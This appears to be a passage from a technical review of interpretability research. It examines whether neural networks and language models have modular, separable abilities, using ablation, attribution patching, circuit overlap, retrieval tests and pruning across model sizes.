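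### Directions that carry information but don't matter

In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, with a cue indicating which to report. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each explained about three quarters of the variance, and the two were almost orthogonal, with an average cosine of −0.03. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even though the reasoning in the chain of claims would place them in separate modules for motion and colour.

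Larger subspaces did matter, but no rotation could separate them. The DDI stayed near zero for groups of neurons and for rotations, at every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. General linear maps with 15 dimensions per function reached 0.28. The following averages show the effect of removing each part:

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.872 | 0.872 |
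| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

Subtracting the larger side effect (0.036) from the smaller intended drop (0.314) gives a DDI of about 0.28. The ceiling for the DDI is about 0.37, because each decision has two options and accuracy can't be expected to fall much below 0.5. Removing the motion subspace reduced motion judgements almost to guessing.

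These networks had orthogonal directions with almost no effect on behaviour, and functionally separate subspaces that were not orthogonal. The comparison may understate the importance of the single directions, since removing one dimension out of 256 is a much smaller intervention than removing 15. The network may also carry the same information in other directions. Both possibilities are reasons not to infer function from the angle between two directions.

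The last row of the table also shows that the separation was incomplete. Everything outside the two subspaces contributed about equally to both judgements, and Saha and colleagues interpret this as shared or redundant information.

### Whether a flexible map creates the separation

A general linear map is flexible enough that it could create the separation it is used to detect. Two small subspaces of a wide layer almost never share a direction, and whenever they don't, some invertible linear map can put them in separate blocks of coordinates. The existence of such a map is therefore no evidence of modularity.

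The ablation test is stricter, because ablating each block has to affect one task and spare the other. In one control, Saha and colleagues took the ten networks that judged motion and colour and compared their learned maps with random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The learned maps had an average DDI of 0.26, and the random maps averaged 0.0009. In another control, they trained maps after shuffling the correct answers, and these averaged 0.01.

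Those two controls are fairly easy to pass. A random 15-dimensional subspace probably contains little that either function uses, so removing it should do little harm. Much the same is true of a subspace fitted to meaningless answers. The related task pairs are a better control, because the maps were just as flexible and could fit real answers, but still couldn't separate the tasks. A rotation, which can't stretch anything, also achieved most of the tanh network's score on Anti and DM1. The objection is therefore stronger against the motion and colour result, where only the general map worked.

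### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues used a retrieval test instead of ablation for pretrained vision and language models. They trained Q on examples that share one property but not another, then found each example's nearest neighbours within each block. In the vision test, every image had 99 others with the same content in a different artistic style, and 99 with the same style but different content.

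In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, a general linear map separated the representation into a style block and a content block. An image's neighbours included 16 times as many same-style images in the style block as in the content block, and 5.3 times as many same-content images in the content block as in the style block. With a rotation instead of a general linear map, these ratios were 7.2 and 2.6. With groups of neurons as the blocks, both were close to 1. Content and style therefore share neurons but can be partly separated into different subspaces.

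The separation of content from style did not generally increase with model size. Across the four Swin models, from smallest to largest, the style ratio for general linear maps was 14.2, 9.2, 16.1 and 14.9. In the standard vision transformers, the style ratio rose steadily from 4.0 to 17.0, but the content ratio went up and down. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed almost no separation at any size. ResNets were one of the two architectures in which Ramasesh and colleagues found that class overlap falls with size, so class overlap can decline without content separating from style.

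In language models, the two properties were syntax and meaning. A sentence's syntactic counterparts shared its grammatical template but had different content, and its semantic counterparts were paraphrases. The score below is the fraction of the correct block's retrieval accuracy lost by using the other block instead. It is 0 if both blocks do equally well and 1 if only the correct block finds the counterpart as the nearest neighbour.

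| Model | Parameters | Syntax, rotation | Meaning, rotation | Syntax, linear map | Meaning, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Groups of neurons scored between 0 and 0.33. Separation by rotation, the level most relevant to orthogonality, did not improve with size, and the smallest model had the highest syntax score. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and the largest is small by current standards. Still, these results give no evidence that syntax and meaning become more separable as models grow.

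Retrieval is also much weaker evidence of separate function than ablation. Suppose a block contains one number for content and one for style. Multiplying the style number by 0.01 makes the nearest neighbours match on content, although the block still contains all the information about style. A general linear map can rescale directions like this and a rotation can't, which could explain part of the linear map's advantage over the rotation. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels, retrieval fell to about chance, so the maps were using real structure. But that control doesn't show that each block contains only one kind of information.

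Shared words may also explain part of the language result. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share many words. They report that sentences with the same template rarely have the same word in the same position, but the examples they give repeat words such as "through", "their" and "when". Because they averaged the activations over all the words in a sentence, even a few repetitions could contribute to the result.

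This test treats syntax and meaning as properties of a sentence, not as tasks the model has to perform, so a block that groups sentences by grammar may not affect whether the model writes grammatically. Saha and colleagues suggest, as the next step, removing a block and measuring the change in behaviour. Ablation experiments on large language models do this for groups of neurons.

### From separate machinery to separate storage

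Even a clean double dissociation does not settle whether the network stores the tasks in separate weights, because the same weights can produce activity in separate subspaces. In the rotated example, every weight into or out of the first neuron affects both tasks. A recurrent network uses the same recurrent weights to update its activity at every step of every task.

Driscoll and colleagues give an example of an ability that isn't stored separately. They trained networks on every task except the one that requires remembering a direction and responding in the opposite direction. Then they froze all the existing weights and trained only a new input vector indicating the missing task. In a network with 256 units, that vector has 256 numbers, compared with 65,536 recurrent weights. The networks learned the task, and they could still do the others because the recurrent weights hadn't changed.

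Networks that had learned only two other tasks, one with an opposite response and one with a memory period, picked up the new task about as quickly as networks with a wider range of earlier training. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction were much slower, or failed. The new ability mostly combined parts that the network had learned for other tasks, so it depended on the same recurrent weights that stored those parts.

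Training only a new input vector worked less well for two tasks, which required the network to judge whether a second stimulus matched the first or was its opposite. Each relied on dynamics that no other task used. Training the whole network gave better results on both, which suggests that they needed changes to the recurrent weights that training on the other tasks had not produced.

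## Ablation tests for separate abilities in language models

Han and colleagues used ablation to look for unit-level modularity in large language models. They found the neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks, then disrupted one task's neurons while the model did another task. If formal reasoning and language have separate machinery, disrupting the neurons for addition should make a model worse at solving equations but not at grammar. These experiments are relevant to the function claim but provide little evidence about the overlap claim, because they did not measure the angles between task representations.

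### Tasks and models

The tasks cover four domains, which neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain:

- Eight language tasks, such as choosing "boy" or "boys" after "that" or "those".
- Twenty formal reasoning tasks, of which nine are arithmetic, four are logic and seven involve code or simple algorithms.
- Nine physical reasoning tasks, such as judging whether an object will float.
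- Nine social reasoning tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after winning a competition.

The problems come in pairs that differ in one detail (minimal pairs). For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the pairs where it answered both problems correctly, and dropped any task where it did this for less than 60% of pairs (guessing would give 25%). They tested six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Each model passed at least 35 of the 46 tasks, and the highest count was all 46.

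### Attribution patching

Activation patching is the direct way to test a neuron. For example, the original problem might be 86 + 15, whose answer is 101, and the alternative 86 + 16, whose answer is 102. *L* is the model's score for "101" minus its score for "102" on the original problem. Researchers replace one neuron's activation with its value on the alternative problem, run the rest of the network, and measure how far *L* falls.

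Ablating neurons one at a time is too slow for models with millions of them. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains, it takes one run for every combination of neuron and problem. The largest of the six models has about 2.5 million neurons of the relevant kind, so testing them on a thousand problems would take about 2.5 billion runs.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If the neuron's activation is *z* on the original problem and *z′* on the alternative, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

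*L*(*z′*) ≈ *L*(*z*) + (*z′* − *z*) × ∂*L*/∂*z*

so the expected fall in *L*, which is the neuron's attribution score, is

(*z* − *z′*) × ∂*L*/∂*z*

Running the model on both problems gives every activation, and one backward pass gives every derivative. A neuron with a derivative of 0.5 and activations of 3 on the original problem and 1 on the alternative gets a score of 1. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the detail that changed and the answer is sensitive to the neuron.

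Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last position of the prompt and added them up over all the pairs in a task. They scored only neurons in the feed-forward (MLP) layers, not attention heads. For each task they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

The linear estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and actual effects for connections between model components and found an *R*² of only 0.27. In one case it examined closely, the effect levelled off as the activation changed, so the slope at the starting point overestimated it. This matters less for the ablation results below, because they measure real changes in accuracy, and a poor choice of neurons would be more likely to weaken those results than to create them.

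### Overlap and accuracy loss

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

For the ablations, the researchers ran the model on one task while giving another task's neurons the values they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

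| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Loss on other domains from ablating this one | Loss on this domain from ablating others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The clearest split is between language and the other domains, and it holds in both directions. Social reasoning is the weakest case. It depended more on its own neurons than on those of other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant.

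The average of 25.9 points comes mostly from formal reasoning. With 20 tasks, that domain supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations, and weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1. Some of the formal tasks are also nearly the same, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two written in words, and a model unsurprisingly uses many of the same neurons for both.

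The 3.0% overlap between tasks from different domains is also roughly 60 times the 0.05% or so expected for two random lists that each contain 0.1% of the neurons, so these tasks are not fully separate. Tasks from the same domain do not all rely on one set of neurons, since an overlap of 12.9% means that two such tasks have only about 23% of their listed neurons in common.

### How much of an ability the ablations remove

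Replacing neurons' values with their values from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared this method in Qwen2.5-32B with setting the same neurons to their average values or to zero. The table gives the within-domain accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Domain | Alternative values | Average values | Zero |
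|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Under all three methods, performance fell more on tasks in the same domain than on tasks in other domains. But the losses under the two gentler methods were small. A model that loses 1.8 points on physical reasoning has kept nearly all of its ability, so these 0.1% of neurons are far from a complete physical reasoning module.

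Ablating more neurons does more damage, but the damage becomes less selective. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over the six models. The accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B with alternative values, averaged with equal weight for each domain.

| Neurons per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Loss within domain | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
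| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, but random lists of 5% of the neurons would overlap by only about 2.6%, well below the 10.2% between domains. Han and colleagues infer that the specialised neurons are concentrated at the top of each list and that lower-ranked ones are more often shared. So "modular" describes the most important neurons better than it describes everything a task depends on.

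### What minimal pairs leave out

Attribution patching can't detect components whose activations are the same on both versions of a problem. Suppose a neuron activates when the prompt contains a sum, and its activation is 5 for both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Its score is (5 − 5) × ∂*L*/∂*z* = 0, whatever the derivative, even if the model couldn't add without it.

The main ablation method would also miss the neuron's importance, because it would replace the neuron's value of 5 with another 5. Zero ablation would reveal that importance, but Han and colleagues applied it only to neurons that attribution patching had already selected.

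Many functions that tasks share may be like this, such as following the instruction in the prompt or keeping track of where the question ends. Leaving them out makes the tasks look more separate than they are. But a shared neuron that carries the changed detail would still appear on both lists, such as one that compares sizes in both sorting and physical reasoning.

### Similar prompts and similar answers

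Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, which might explain why they use the same neurons. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks first by neuron overlap and then by prompt similarity, and comparing each grouping with the four domains. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best grouping from four measures of text similarity, which used sentence embeddings, scored 0.39.

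Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after a regression controlled for text similarity. The estimated effect of sharing a domain was smaller when similarity was measured with sentence embeddings (0.14) than with the three cruder measures (0.38 to 0.47), so similar meaning may explain part of the overlap but apparently not all of it.

These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. The neurons were selected at the position where the model is about to produce its answer. The arithmetic tasks all require numbers, and several grammar tasks require a singular or plural noun, so some neurons may be on the list because they promote a type of word. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) found that changing the answer word in synthetic grammar tasks replaced about 85% of the listed neurons in a much smaller model.

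Prompt format may also be one reason why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks begin with two worked examples, compared with three of the nine social tasks.

### Circuits for grammar and for other abilities

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) had already asked a similar question in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Formal tasks concern the form of language, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. Functional tasks involve using language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which box contains an apple. The study covered five tasks of each kind in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

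Instead of listing neurons, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that is enough for the model to do a task. To test one, they ran the model on the original prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from an alternative prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

*F* = (*m*_C − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

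where *m* is the intact model's score, *m*₀ is its score when everything comes from the alternative prompt, and *m*_C is its score with only the circuit intact. If these are 4, −4 and 2.8, the faithfulness is 6.8/8 = 0.85, the minimum that Hanna and colleagues required. On average, the smallest circuit, for subject–verb agreement, needed 0.71% of a model's connections. The largest, for recalling the colours of objects, needed 3.00%.

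This test is stricter than ablation alone. If ablation impairs a task, the removed parts are necessary for it, but they may not be sufficient, and other parts may also be involved. However, connections outside the circuit still carry their values from the alternative prompt, so the test can again miss parts that both prompts use in the same way.

The overlap between circuits gave little support for a language module. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of one formal and one functional task. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance, but the formal tasks did not form a distinct group.

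Hanna and colleagues got a different result from a second test, in which they ran the circuit for one task on another task. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. Circuits can share few connections and still partly substitute for one another, perhaps because the shared connections account for much of their performance.

The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement with Han and colleagues, who found clear overlap among language tasks. Three of their eight language tasks test versions of the same rule, that a word like "this" or "these" must match its noun. The formal tasks in the circuit study were more varied, ranging from pronouns to the plurals of made-up words. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues looked at 67 features of English grammar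 in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement share units. Similar rules can share neurons even if grammar as a whole has no single module.

### Neurons that respond more to sentences

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied a method from brain imaging to language models. Neuroscientists locate language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons whose activity differed most between the same two kinds of input. Setting these neurons to zero impaired the models' performance on language tasks, but attempts to find similar groups for reasoning had mixed results.

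Hanna and colleagues doubt that even the language result reveals a language network. A few neurons in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation is likely to select these neurons, and models depend on them so heavily that rounding their values can ruin performance. Zeroing them might therefore damage many abilities besides language. Attribution patching partly avoids this problem because it gives a neuron with a large activation a low score if that neuron barely affects the answer.

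### Do larger models separate abilities more?

The six models in the main study show no clear trend with size. Each ratio in the table is the within-domain figure divided by the cross-domain figure, so a higher ratio means more separation.

| Model | Parameters | Overlap ratio | Ablation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 5.9 | 12.3 |
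| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 123 billion | 4.3 | 8.5 |

Both ratios are higher in the larger Mistral model than in the smaller one, but slightly lower in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one. The two 32-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers and neurons, yet their overlap ratios differ by more than those of the two Mistral models, even though one Mistral model is five times the size of the other. The models also passed different sets of tasks, which makes the comparison uneven. These figures don't rule out a modest effect of size, but they show no sign of a large one.

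Han and colleagues also analysed GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and found only a division between language and everything else. Within-domain overlap was 2.7 times cross-domain overlap, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6, which was of borderline statistical significance.

This result isn't evidence that modules appear with scale, because GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks and so had no reasoning abilities to locate. It got both versions right on 77% of the language pairs, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. The reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer for both versions.

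Han and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the modular pattern depends on a model being able to do the tasks. The comparison behind this conclusion is somewhat uneven, since they kept all 46 tasks for GPT-2 but only the tasks each larger model had passed. They also tested no model between 124 million and 24 billion parameters, so their results can't establish whether separation would increase with size among models that can all do the tasks.

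### Overlap before and during learning

Li and Li also tracked neuron overlap during training. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch twice and ran attribution patching at every step. They used eight language tasks, four physical tasks and two social tasks, and listed the top 1% of neurons for each task.

Some overlap existed before training. In a model with random weights, two versions of the "this" and "these" task, one with regular nouns and one with irregular nouns, had 15.3% of their listed neurons in common, compared with 1% expected by chance. The model could do neither task, so the overlap must have come from the similarity of the prompts and the structure of the network. Overlap between neuron lists is therefore not enough to show a shared ability, and a study of scale would need an untrained model of each size for comparison.

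By step 85, the figure for these two tasks had risen to 53.6%, with much of the increase in two sudden jumps. Physical tasks, which the model was not learning, mostly overlapped no more with one another than with tasks from other domains. These results fit the idea that specialisation follows learning, but they come from two short runs of a single model, and Li and Li did not test the effect of removing the neurons.

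They also propose that physical reasoning becomes modular somewhere between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, but their measured results don't test the effect of model size. They have not carried out their training run at 2.8 billion, and they describe the evidence from existing models of that size as "relayed". They also have not run a planned set of 22 tasks meant to separate the effects of wording, answer type and sentence structure.

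### Direct searches for modularity by size

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, from a 2022 research programme, began with the hypothesis that larger networks might be more modular. It compared two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, on four news articles, three machine learning papers and three pieces of code. It measured the cosines between activations at each layer.

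In both models, all the texts looked alike in the first layer and then grew less similar. In later layers, texts of the same kind became more alike, except for the news articles, which had little similarity to one another. The project found no strong evidence for or against modularity, and was unlikely to settle the question with only ten texts and no ablation.

Pruning, which permanently removes neurons, is a more direct approach. In one method, experimenters count how often each feed-forward neuron is active on code and on general text, then remove the neurons with the highest ratio of code activity to text activity. They test how well the model predicts tokens of each kind, and repeat. They can then score the separation from 0%, if both abilities decline together, to 100%, if one disappears before the other declines.

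In early experiments of this kind on OPT and Galactica, two families of Meta models, larger models showed more separation. Scores for separating code from general text were about 45–65% for smaller models and 65–75% for larger ones. Separating Python from other code was harder, with scores of about 0–20% for smaller models and 20–35% for larger ones.

This is the most direct evidence here that abilities become easier to separate as models grow, but it is weak. The general text included some code, and the scores were not corrected for the effect of random pruning. Larger models also start out better at both kinds of prediction. A model must predict Python well before it can lose that skill selectively, so size and competence are confounded here too.

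*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) also pruned OPT and Galactica models and found that removing feed-forward neurons was more selective than removing neurons in the attention layers. It suggests that this may be because the models were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, in their feed-forward layers. If so, how separable a model's abilities are depends partly on how it was trained, and a comparison across sizes would have to use the same training method.

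*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) covers a wider range of sizes than earlier work, applying the brain-imaging method to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It ablated the neurons selected for mathematics or for reasoning about other minds, and compared the damage with the effect of ablating random neurons or the least active ones. These comparisons test whether the method finds neurons that matter within a given model. They were not designed to isolate the effect of size, which would require models that share a training recipe and can all do the tasks.

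### Lost performance and stored knowledge

Ablation changes activations, not weights, so an ability can fail even though the knowledge behind it is intact. Suppose an early layer retrieves the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and a later neuron passes the answer to the output. Setting that neuron to zero makes the model fail to name the capital, but the weights that hold the fact have not changed.

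This is a realistic concern for the neurons that Han and colleagues ablated. The researchers selected them at the last position of the prompt, and the reasoning neurons were mostly in the middle and later layers, so the neurons may do more to turn a result into an answer than to compute the result.

In one demonstration, they set 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons to zero and asked it how days in a hot car would affect a rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This illustrates separate function, but it is a single example, and the result would look the same if the model still held the relevant physics but could no longer use it.

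Pruning comes closer to testing storage, because it deletes the neurons' weights as well as their activity. *Dissecting Language Models* hypothesises that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. Briefly retraining the pruned model on the lost ability could test this. If the model relearned the ability much faster than one that had never learned it, some of the knowledge must have survived elsewhere. Slow recovery would suggest that the deleted weights held something essential, but other abilities might have depended on those weights too.
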